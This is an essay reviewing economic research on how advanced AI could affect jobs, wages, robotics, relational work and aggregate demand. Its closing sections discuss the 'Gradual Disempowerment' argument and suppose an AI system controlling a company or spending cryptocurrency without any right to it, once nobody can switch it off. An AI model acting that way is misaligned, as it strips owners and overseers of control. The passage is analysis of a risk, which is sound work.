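In an extension of the model, compute grows until AI agents can attempt every problem firms have. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed. With an AI adviser, such a person solves 85% of problems, but an AI agent solves just as many by itself, and idle agents now cost nothing to use. The ceiling that compute sets on these people's pay therefore drops to zero. People who know more than the AI still have work, because they can solve problems it can't. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* uses health care as an example. If there were enough compute to screen every medical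 issue with AI alone, staff who knew less than the AI would be redundant.

Office work under an AI solver may therefore be temporary. It requires an AI that can give good advice but is too scarce to do all the work itself. How long that lasts depends on how fast the amount of worthwhile work grows, and the model takes that amount as given. If cheap legal advice led people to ask ten times as many legal questions, firms would need much more compute before anyone became redundant.

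An expert who can solve every problem earns 2.00 with either AI in the table, but Ide and Talamàs find that such experts are worse off once AI can solve every problem too.

### AI-directed physical work

An AI that can't move physical objects is similar to one that can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs model only cognitive work, but the comparison suggests that people could benefit from following an AI's instructions for as long as it needs them for physical work.

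In a note on rapid industrial growth for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, human labourers take instructions from AI systems. In the second, robots replace the labourers, and in the third, microscopic machines replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, partly because there is much more data on how people do office tasks than on how they do physical ones. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system straight away, whereas building millions of robots would take years.

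During the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and it could coordinate many people on a complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Rise in output | Evidence or reasoning |
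|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | The best firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | Many office workers switch to manual jobs |

The three figures multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10 in what they call a rough note. The total may be too high because workers also need equipment. If equipment stayed the same and labour received 60% of income, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling both the number of workers and what each can do would raise output 2.3-fold instead of fourfold. With the threefold gain from better organisation, output would rise about sevenfold. The threefold gain is also uncertain, since some of the best firms may owe their productivity to better machines or more profitable markets, which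 an AI manager couldn't give to everyone.

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure what would happen to wages. They think pay for physical work might rise, but say this is less clear if many more people start doing it. In the sevenfold case, with twice as many workers, output per worker would be about three and a half times as high. Average pay would rise by the same factor if workers kept 60% of income. They might keep less if, for example, one company controlled the best system for directing work and could charge employers heavily for it.

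Pay might also become more equal, because AI direction could make workers easier to replace with one another. Suppose a novice earns $20 an hour and an electrician earns $45, mainly for knowing what to do. If an AI can supply that knowledge cheaply, customers might pay either of them $30 an hour, which is $10 more for the novice and $15 less for the electrician.

### Which trades might follow

In *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes getting an app for a whistle-controlled synthesiser into Apple's Mac App Store. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked out what had to be done, changed the software to meet Apple's rules and told Kaufman which buttons to click. Kaufman still had to record a video that involved whistling, register as a developer and tidy up the app's description. Kaufman calls this kind of work teleoperation, with a person in place of the robot.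 Apple accepted the app at the first attempt. Kaufman thinks a first-time Mac developer couldn't have managed that without AI.

Kaufman found the work fairly mindless and didn't try to understand the process. Claude was still only a tool, because Kaufman could have stopped at any time. But Kaufman expects some start-up founders to put AI systems in charge of their employees, and thinks early versions of these jobs will be frustrating because the AI will delegate badly.

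The trades that Kaufman thinks are most exposed combine three features:

- The physical movements are fairly simple.
- Timing isn't critical.
- Employers currently pay a lot for knowledge and judgement.

Electricians, mechanics, inspectors and healthcare technicians fit this description. Driving doesn't fit because an AI couldn't talk a first-time driver through a busy junction. Kaufman expects regulation to affect which workers start taking instructions from AI first. Heating and air-conditioning technicians, who often don't need a licence, would start before electricians, who do. Surgeons would start much later, since their work is heavily regulated and mistakes can kill the patient within minutes.

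An AI could change a trade by directing only part of a job. Kaufman suggests that novices might do 90% of the work while some of the former professionals do the remaining 10%. If the amount of electrical work stayed the same, 100 electricians would have enough expert work for only ten of them. Demand would have to grow tenfold to keep all 100 busy with expert work.

Kaufman argues that most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert looking over their shoulder, since that is how apprentices learn. But apprenticeships last years, which suggests apprentices also learn things that are hard to teach through instructions, such as how tight a connection should feel. Kaufman doesn't report any trials with novice electricians, so the 90% figure is only an illustration.

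Kaufman thinks teleoperation would be very productive but mostly bad, mainly because advances in AI would lead to further advances more quickly. Society would then have less time to adapt, and companies might deploy immature technology widely.

### How soon robots could replace the hands

AI-directed labour would last until robots could do the same physical work more cheaply. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can build more robots without human help, their number could double about every year.

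American manufacturing produces output worth about half its physical capital each year, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. The estimate assumes that the robot costs $100,000, works around the clock and is twice as productive as an average labourer who earns $40,000 a year. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to between one and two years because building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, then falls to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and planners.

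The note's main text gives a doubling time of around a year for the number of robots, but the end of an appendix suggests a few years. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They think the number of robots might eventually double within days or weeks.

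By one estimate, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built by 2025. Reaching a billion would take about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, it would take less than six years. So even at these fast rates, people could work under AI direction for several years after robots became able to build themselves. Car factories could shorten that period by switching to robot production, while shortages of parts or energy could lengthen it.

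Once robots were plentiful, they would hold down pay for the physical work they could do. If the $100,000 robot lost 35% of its value a year and investors required a 4% return, it would have to earn $39,000 a year. It does the work of six people, so each person's work would cost $6,500 a year, plus energy and repairs.

Robots are still far from working without people. In Chinese clothing factories, robots made by the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time for one type of product and fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, but its general manager says its robots can't run a whole production process without people.

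Humanoid robots are also slow. Aitu's chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30% of a person's in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 25%, a robot that ran day and night would do less than one person does in a single shift. The report also describes driving screws as hard for the robots, because the threads have to line up and an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand when a nut isn't quite standard.

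Some robots are already faster than people at a single task. Xinhua reports that one made by PIABOT Robotics cut the time to tap a hole in a seat-belt part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Factories are also buying more humanoid robots, and the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own into its factories in 2026, according to 潮新闻.

Homes are harder for robots because each one is different. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of their trials at household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. At that rate, a robot given five unrelated chores would finish all of them only about 6% of the time. But a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9% of its trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

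That difference affects how long AI-directed labour would last, because workers who wear cameras so an AI can direct them would also record training data for robots.

### Checking what AI produces

Some people might earn high pay because AI systems need them for something other than their hands. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes it cheap to produce work, the scarce task becomes checking it. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

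$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where w is the checker's pay, t is how long it takes for a mistake to come to light and S is the checker's experience. A compiler finds some coding errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment might take years to show. Experienced people can often spot a problem before it causes harm, which makes them quicker and better paid.

If pay rises faster than experience, the best checkers cost more per check even though they are faster. Suppose an expert has four times a colleague's experience and earns eight times as much. The expert takes a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much.

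A firm will pay an expert to check an AI's work only if mistakes would be expensive for the firm. Suppose the work has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and the expert would catch every such mistake. If the firm is liable for all the damage, the check is worth up to $10,000 to it. If it is liable for only 5%, the check is worth up to $500, and the firm might release the work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect experts to find this work mainly in fields with strict liability or regulation, such as health care, finance and defence.

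Not all of these experts would be working for AI systems, since a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis is only using a tool.

Catalini and colleagues give several reasons why the work might not last. Software can run any check that someone can turn into a measurable test. Experts also produce training data each time they correct an AI, which makes the next correction easier to automate. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Like the plumbers who record their repairs, an expert gains little by refusing, because a rival will probably provide the data.

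A shortage of new experts could keep pay high for those who remain. People usually learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so firms that automate this work stop training people who could later check for mistakes. Realistic simulations could replace some of the lost practice, but they wouldn't protect checkers permanently, because AI could learn any task that a simulation reproduced perfectly.

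Firms could also use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems with similar designs and training might share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases. An independent checker that missed one mistake in ten would cut the rate to 0.2%. A checker with many of the same blind spots as the AI might miss six in ten, which would cut the rate only to 1.2%. If that checker costs almost nothing, the firm might use it anyway and believe its work is much safer than it is.

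If AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check, this gives people a lasting role only if people catch mistakes that the AI checkers miss. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI checkers share many of these systems' errors, but they don't measure how many. Developers could try to reduce the overlap by training checkers separately, on different data. If that worked, firms would need far fewer human checkers.

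People might still have to take legal responsibility for what AI does, as Andon Labs does for its AI-run shop. But much of the income from taking that responsibility could go to the owners of capital. Catalini and colleagues expect firms with enough money to cover large losses to dominate the market for guaranteed AI work. An expert at one of these firms might earn a good salary, while the owners receive the return for bearing the risk.

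### Building AI

The engineers and researchers who build AI could do even better, at least for a while. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes customer service staff and routine coders. The second group, which AI can't replace, builds AI and can also work elsewhere in the economy. The third group, which includes nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

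As AI becomes more productive, AI companies and other employers compete for the people who can build it. Workers whom AI can replace have to accept the same price as AI, which keeps falling. The ratio of builders' pay to these workers' pay is

$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = (A\Phi)^{1/\alpha}$$

where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI and Φ is a constant that depends on α. With α = 0.5, Φ is also 0.5, and the ratio rises with the square of A.

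In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, the three groups are the same size and start with the same pay. Firms begin to use AI when A reaches 2. By the time A reaches about 3.5, AI has replaced the first group everywhere except in AI production. Total output and the pay of nurses and managers have both risen by 10%. Builders earn 65% more than before, while workers whom AI can replace earn 45% less.

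Retraining wouldn't narrow this gap during the transition. If some routine coders became AI engineers, AI production would expand until the pay ratio returned to its old level. The coders who retrained would earn much more, but those who didn't would be no better off relative to the engineers.

Most of these builders don't work for AI systems either, though that would change if AI systems planned the research and asked people to run the experiments.

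Jackson and Kanik also consider what happens when AI helps to build AI. In that version, the gap between builders and replaceable workers widens without limit. But AI still takes over only the replaceable workers' tasks, because the model assumes that builders can't be replaced. This is the assumption most in doubt, since leading developers are trying to automate AI research. If builders' share of the cost of producing AI fell to zero, their premium would disappear. An engineer whose work AI learned to do near the end of the transition would move from the best-paid group to the worst-paid and earn a third as much.

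## Whether people will keep paying for human work

The jobs described so far last only as long as AI systems need something people have, such as hands, judgement or training data. But people could also keep working for one another. Even if a robot cut hair perfectly, some customers might pay extra for a human barber.

Relational work is work that buyers value partly because a person does it. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) makes the fullest case that relational work could keep many people employed. If that case is right, the conjecture's third claim is wrong, because most of the remaining work would be for other people.

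### From cheap goods to human services

Imas's first example is Starbucks. Machines can make coffee, and Starbucks increasingly automated its business and ran its shops with fewer workers. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes had led more customers to stay. But one company's change of plan is weak evidence, and Starbucks's policy is still to expand AI wherever it helps staff serve customers, according to Fortune (2026).

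The general argument has four steps:

1. AI makes automated goods much cheaper.
2. Buyers have more money left over, so they are richer in real terms.
3. Richer buyers spend a larger share of their money on services they value partly because a person provides them.
4. Firms can't automate those services without destroying part of what customers pay for, so spending and jobs move there.

Something similar happened with farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services.

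Imas expects relational work to keep labour's share of income well above zero, though the share may well fall. The argument applies mainly to rich countries, since many poorer ones depend on producing the goods that AI would make cheap.

### What richer people buy

The third step is the hardest to establish. Suppose a family's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 while all prices stay the same. If its spending on restaurants, lessons and child care triples from $5,000 to $15,000, that spending rises from 10% to 15% of its income. Economists call this an income effect. A price effect is a change in spending caused by some goods becoming cheaper relative to others.

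Imas relies on a 2021 study by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri. They estimated that income effects account for over 75% of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services. If so, growth would keep moving spending towards services even if machines improved equally fast in every sector.

Household budgets fit this pattern. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

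Neither finding shows that people want a human provider. Services include phone contracts and streaming, which need little human contact. A rich family may have hired a tutor in 2022 simply because no machine taught as well.

Trammell also doubts that what rich people buy today predicts what everyone will buy as they get richer. He cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer. New technology kept creating uses for capital, and this outweighed the effect of higher incomes. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

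### Which jobs pass the test

One can test whether a job is relational by asking how much less the buyer would pay if a machine delivered exactly the same result.

People clearly prefer human competitors in sport. They spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although computers play better. But sport and the arts are a small part of the economy. Trammell estimates that arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of American output, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6%.

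Only some art buyers care who made the work. A collector does, but a hotel furnishing 200 bedrooms may not. In restaurants, diners may enjoy a waiter who remembers them, but they rarely know who washed the dishes.

Therapy and teaching are harder to judge. A patient wants to feel better and a student wants to pass an exam, and a machine might help with both. But feeling understood by another person may be part of how therapy works, and a child may try harder for a teacher whose opinion they care about. If so, a machine would need a different method that worked as well.

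These uncertain cases matter most for employment. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality, therapy and similar services. In the conversation Patel recorded in June 2026, Imas said that doctors are a better example to think about than ballerinas and other performers. A doctor spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If machines did all of that and patients would still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them, the job would be relational.

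However, there might be far fewer such jobs. If only a quarter of the hours in those 50 million jobs are relational, 12.5 million people could do all the relational work. Demand for that work would have to quadruple to keep all 50 million people employed.

### Experiments with real money

People often say they prefer human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-made equivalent. Experiments with real money provide much weaker support for this preference.

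In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They told half the readers that AI had written it and let the others believe it was by the author Jason Brown. Readers then chose how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending.

The AI label caused a modest but clear drop of 0.28 standard deviations in readers' ratings of the story. But the average amount readers would pay differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, which could easily be chance. The label made no significant difference even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing. However, readers decided how much to pay halfway through the story, and an AI label might put more people off starting one.

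In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people make better products than AI and whether buyers care. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed games by itself. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play each game instead of a basic version.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for human-designed games. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals from creative industries. Amateurs had expected their own games to win by 9 cents, and the professionals by 17.

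Telling buyers who had designed each game made little difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. But the estimate is imprecise, and the reported p-value implies that a human label could be worth up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers offered for a human-designed game in the first study. The human designers worked with an AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about things people make entirely by themselves.

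Imas has more favourable evidence from work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for art prints. Offering a single copy instead of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, a stronger claim than the essay's figures support.

Imas attributes the result to people's desire for things others can't have. In experiments by Imas and Madarász, people offered more for a product when others were barred from buying it. In one, offers roughly doubled, even though the product was the same and the researchers chose at random whom to exclude. But a company could also make a robot-built watch and sell only one, so exclusivity helps human workers only if buyers doubt that an AI-made object is unique.

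These results could all be right if people pay for a human maker mainly when they get something scarce and personal. An hour with a nurse is harder to copy than a story or a computer game. But none of these experiments tested care, teaching or therapy, the services that make up most of the jobs Imas counts.

### When buyers can't tell the difference

In the game experiment, buyers who didn't know who had designed each game couldn't tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human-designed games a 58% chance.

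People who prefer human work may still end up buying AI-generated work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analysed 542,208 guesses by 11,123 people about whether pictures were human-made or AI-generated. When people loved an AI-generated picture, they tended to think a human had made it. A dishonest seller could therefore pass off AI-generated pictures as human-made and charge extra for them without employing an artist.

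Reliable labels would help, and comparison with AI might even raise the price of human work. According to Columbia Business School, participants in one study valued a piece of art more highly when they compared it with AI art than when nobody mentioned AI. In-person services such as haircuts need labels less, because customers can see who is doing the work.

### Would people refuse a better therapist?

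Restrepo asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the client perfectly, never tired and was always available. Restrepo also asks whether people would keep sick children from better medical treatment because it lacked the human touch.

Few parents would refuse the treatment, but they might still want a nurse in the room. Therapy is a stronger example because the conversation is the treatment, so a client who chooses an AI therapist may have no other reason to pay a person.

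Suppose AI therapy costs $5 a session, and a client would pay $60 extra for an equally effective human therapist. The human can charge up to $65. If the AI improves enough to make each session worth $40 more to the client, and its price stays the same, the human can charge only $25. The client likes human company as much as before, but has a better alternative. Higher incomes could offset this by making the client willing to pay more than $60 extra for a human.

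The taste for human company could also fade as people get used to AI. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might preserve it, since people who prefer dealing with other people are more likely to find a partner and have children. That would take generations, so it would make little difference in the next few decades. Trammell points out that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, so for them a human presence makes the service worse.

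### Where Imas and Trammell part

Trammell agrees that even a mild taste for human services could keep labour's share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e<sup>−K</sup> for machine-made goods and e<sup>−L</sup> for human services. If the amount of human services stays at 1, spending changes as follows:

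| Amount of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while human services stay scarce.

Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because the formula assumes nobody invents new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, only one company can make Coca-Cola, but new drinks have helped cut original Coke's share of American soda sales from over half in 1940 to under a fifth.

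Human services also take time to enjoy. Someone with much better machine-made entertainment at home might skip even a free concert. This argument is weaker for services that take little of the buyer's attention, such as tailoring, and for people who like variety.

In the June 2026 conversation, the two economists largely agreed that labour's share will go to zero if new machine-made goods arrive fast enough and human services don't expand in the same way, even if people buy all the human services they want. Trammell's central prediction is that human services will remain a negligible share of spending, though he thinks it could go either way. Imas declined to forecast because nobody has measured how much customers would pay to keep a person in each part of each job.

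They also disagree about whether the owners of capital will spend their wealth. Imas expects that rich people will want admiration as well as wealth and so will spend, as earlier industrialists did when they built libraries. But Imas had no answer when Patel and Trammell brought up the few who never tire of accumulating wealth. Trammell adds in his essay that rich people can also compete for status by investing, for example by founding rocket companies.

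Trammell has the stronger case on labour's share of income, because past growth has repeatedly created new things to buy. But owners might need to spend only a small part of their income on human work to keep people employed at a decent wage.

### How much the owners would have to spend

Patel observes that people who work for one another can't form a closed economy, because they also buy machine-made goods, and that money goes to the owners of the machines. Workers' incomes stay steady only if the owners spend the same amount on human services.

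Suppose every worker does relational work. Let R be their total wages, m the fraction of those wages they spend on each other's services and O the owners' income. The fraction of their income that owners must spend on human services is

$$s = \frac{(1-m)R}{O}$$

Suppose wages are 60% of income today, pay per worker stays at today's level and workers spend half their wages on each other's services. The table shows what owners would have to spend as the economy grows:

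| Size of economy relative to today | Labour share | Needed share of owners' income | Needed share of owners' spending if they reinvest 80% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 21% | 107%, which is impossible |
| 5 times | 12% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 times | 3% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 100 times | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

In a very rich economy, everyone could keep today's pay even if owners spent only a small share of their income on human services. The most dangerous time for workers is therefore early on, if machines replace most of them before the economy has grown much. Keeping labour's share of income at 60% would be far harder, because owners would have to spend 75% of their income on human services, however large the economy was.

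The number of owners matters too, because relational work often takes up the buyer's time. Suppose owners are 1% of adults, everyone else works 40 hours a week, and half the workers serve other workers. That leaves about 50 workers for each owner, or roughly 2,000 hours of service a week. An owner is awake for about 112 hours a week, so about 18 people would have to attend to each owner at every waking moment. If owners were 10% of adults, each would have fewer than two people attending to them at a time.

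Owners could employ people out of sight, as cooks or gardeners, but they may care less about who does work they never see. They could also pay for performances they watch together, but popular performances tend to make a few stars rich. If relational wages were 10% of an economy 20 times as large as today's, average pay would be 3.3 times today's. If stars took 90% of those wages, everyone else would earn, on average, a third of today's average pay. Stars are less likely to take most of the income in nursing or child care, where one person can look after only a few others.

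### An escape from the conjecture, or a variant of it?

If most people worked for wealthy owners, they would not be working for AI systems as the conjecture claims, but the rest of the conjecture could still hold. In an economy 20 times as large as today's, with pay unchanged, owners would receive 97% of income. To keep everyone employed, they would have to spend 8% of what they didn't reinvest on human services if they reinvested 80% of their income, and 31% if they reinvested 95%.

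Workers would also have less bargaining power, since a strike by personal chefs would only inconvenience their employers. People in these jobs would depend on the tastes of a small group of employers.

With broad ownership, the same kinds of work would be much less servile. If everyone received a dividend from the machines, a music teacher's neighbours could pay for lessons, and the teacher could afford to turn one of them away. Relational work is therefore a way to avoid the conjectured outcome when many people can afford it, but closer to a variant of that outcome when only a few can.

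Some relational jobs could count as work for an AI system. Customers at the café Andon Labs runs may like having a human barista, but an AI agent did the hiring. If it also decided what the barista did from hour to hour, the barista would be working for the agent.

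## Whether an economy could run without human workers or customers

A common objection to the conjecture is that if machines take most people's jobs, workers will have little to spend, so companies will lose their customers and the owners of the machines won't make a profit.

The objection leaves out what the owners spend. Everything an economy produces is income for somebody, and if we ignore government and foreign trade, people either consume that income or invest it. Suppose total income is 100 and workers spend all their wages. Owners consume half their income and invest the rest, except in the last two rows, where they invest more:

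| | Workers' consumption | Owners' consumption | Total consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Wages are 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Wages are 10, owners invest 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 81 |
| Wages are zero, owners invest everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Total spending is 100 in every row. When wages fall from 60 to 10, consumption falls from 80 to 55, but investment rises from 20 to 45. Discount supermarkets would lose most of their customers, while companies that build power stations or yachts would gain customers.

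In the last row, the economy has no human workers or customers. A mine sells metal to a robot factory, the factory sells robots to the mine, and both keep growing. Such an economy would require owners who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake, or AI systems that controlled resources and had no use for consumer goods. Owners who wanted to enjoy their wealth wouldn't choose this, because they would never consume any of it.

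*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) uses Marxist economics to make a more radical version of the objection. Song assumes that only human labour creates new value, and that profit comes from the gap between that value and workers' wages. In this model, profit falls to zero as AI replaces workers, however many customers there are. But if a machine costs $1,000 to run and makes goods that sell for $1,200, its owner earns $200. The owner could lose that profit to competitors, but wouldn't lose it just because no workers were involved.

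### What could go wrong along the way

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which it describes as a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028 about an economic crash caused by AI. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices have fallen 38% from their peak, and labour's share of income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

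The crash comes from a loop in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that sell to them respond to weaker sales by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. Citrini says this loop has no natural brake. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like this push down pay for existing drivers. The effect on spending is large because the best-paid 10% of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending. Software companies then default on their loans, and investors start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market.

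Citrini also uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that there is no such thing, because every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. One of Citrini's examples supports this. A company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices.

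*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) defines Ghost GDP more defensibly as the gap between measured output and the income available for consumption. That gap can grow even if no income disappears. In the table above, output stays at 100 while consumption falls by nearly a third.

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) makes a similar argument to Albrecht's. If output rises, some kind of spending must by definition have risen too. But this doesn't guarantee that output will rise. In Citrini's scenario, output rises at first and then falls for two consecutive quarters, which is consistent with that definition.

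Output can fall if owners save more than companies want to invest. Suppose an economy's income is 100. Workers receive 10% of income and spend all of it, while owners receive the rest, spend half and save the other 45. If companies want to invest only 35, total spending is 90, so companies cut production, which reduces incomes and spending further. Production stops falling at about 78, when owners' savings have fallen to 35.

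Capital Economics sees a plausible risk that a few technology companies will make excess profits from AI and try to save them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how demand could collapse if income moved from workers who still want more goods to owners who already have enough. In early 2026, however, there were plenty of projects to invest in. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of American output. The firm argues that demand would fall permanently only if investment opportunities ran out and governments also failed to redistribute.

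Falling prices might also revive spending. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that new goods would be too attractive for people to hoard their money, and that prices would have to fall until most people could afford plenty of them. He asks where AI companies' revenue would otherwise come from, but it could come from other companies and wealthy owners, as in the lower rows of the table. Cowen is probably right that total demand would hold up, but most people might still be unable to afford much.

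Debt is a more serious problem. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurt had so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence that they do. But even careful borrowers could get into trouble if their pay fell far enough. If Citrini's product manager had a $4,000 monthly mortgage payment, that would be $48,000 a year, more than their entire new income. Falling prices would make this worse if they pulled wages down too, because fixed-rate mortgage payments would stay the same.

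A crash caused by AI would be dangerous, but governments could respond with measures such as cutting interest rates and supporting incomes. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith sees two vaguely plausible ways AI could crash the economy but considers neither very likely. He also points out that the Citrini post has no explicit model, so readers can't check its assumptions.

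### Why firms might keep cutting jobs anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses an explicit model to explain why companies would keep replacing workers even if they could all see that it was costing them customers. In the model, each company keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only part of the loss in sales that its layoffs cause.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the job for $40,000. The worker used to spend half of the wage on the industry's products, and new income replaces only 30% of that spending. The industry then loses $17,500 a year in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that replaced the worker saves $10,000 and loses $1,750 in sales, for a net gain of $8,250. Its nine rivals lose a total of $15,750.

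If all ten companies replace a worker, each saves $10,000 but loses $17,500 in sales. Each would still be better off replacing a worker whatever the others did, so a promise not to do so would be hard to keep. A company with no rivals would keep the worker because it would bear the whole loss.

This partly supports the missing-customers objection, because companies could reduce their own profits by automating. They wouldn't necessarily stop even if they noticed this. But the basic model covers a single industry in which owners spend none of their profits. If owners spend some of their profits there, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear.

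The economy also doesn't collapse in the basic model. Companies produce as much as before and sell it for less, so whoever still has money gets cheaper goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing companies. They say layoffs would have to be larger and faster than any seen by early 2026 for this pattern to appear.

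A long period of stagnant wages might be more likely than a crash. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who had noticed it.

### Who or what could hold the wealth

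If an economy can do without well-paid workers, much depends on who receives the returns from capital. Those returns could go to human owners, to organisations that AI systems run for those owners, or to AI systems themselves.

Human owners could keep holding shares, land and bonds under existing law for as long as courts and police enforced their claims.

Under existing law, people could also let AI run an organisation by delegating enough decisions to it. Andon Labs' AI-run shop is a small example. Shareholders would still own such a company, but an AI system would choose its investments, suppliers and staff. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push companies this way, because those that insist on close human oversight will make slower and worse decisions. They also doubt that people could oversee AI work effectively once AI systems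 were doing so much so quickly.

Delegating management to AI could separate ownership from its benefits. Suppose an AI-run company makes a profit of $1 billion, reinvests 95% of it and pays the remaining $50 million to shareholders, whose shares may also rise in value. The shareholders are still in control if they can order a larger dividend or replace the AI. Their control is much weaker than their legal rights suggest if the company is too complicated for them to judge, or if replacing the AI would ruin the company.

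AI systems could hold wealth themselves only if the law changed or people lost control. A legislature could let AI systems own property, as it lets companies do now. Without such a law, an AI system might still control a company that people owned only on paper, or hold the passwords to a cryptocurrency account and spend the money with no recognised right to do so. The wealth would effectively belong to the AI system once nobody could switch it off and recover the money, but until then its operators would only have delegated control.

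The labour share can't distinguish between these cases, since the money would count as capital income in all of them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

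Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI system tried to take it. They make similar arguments about culture and the state.
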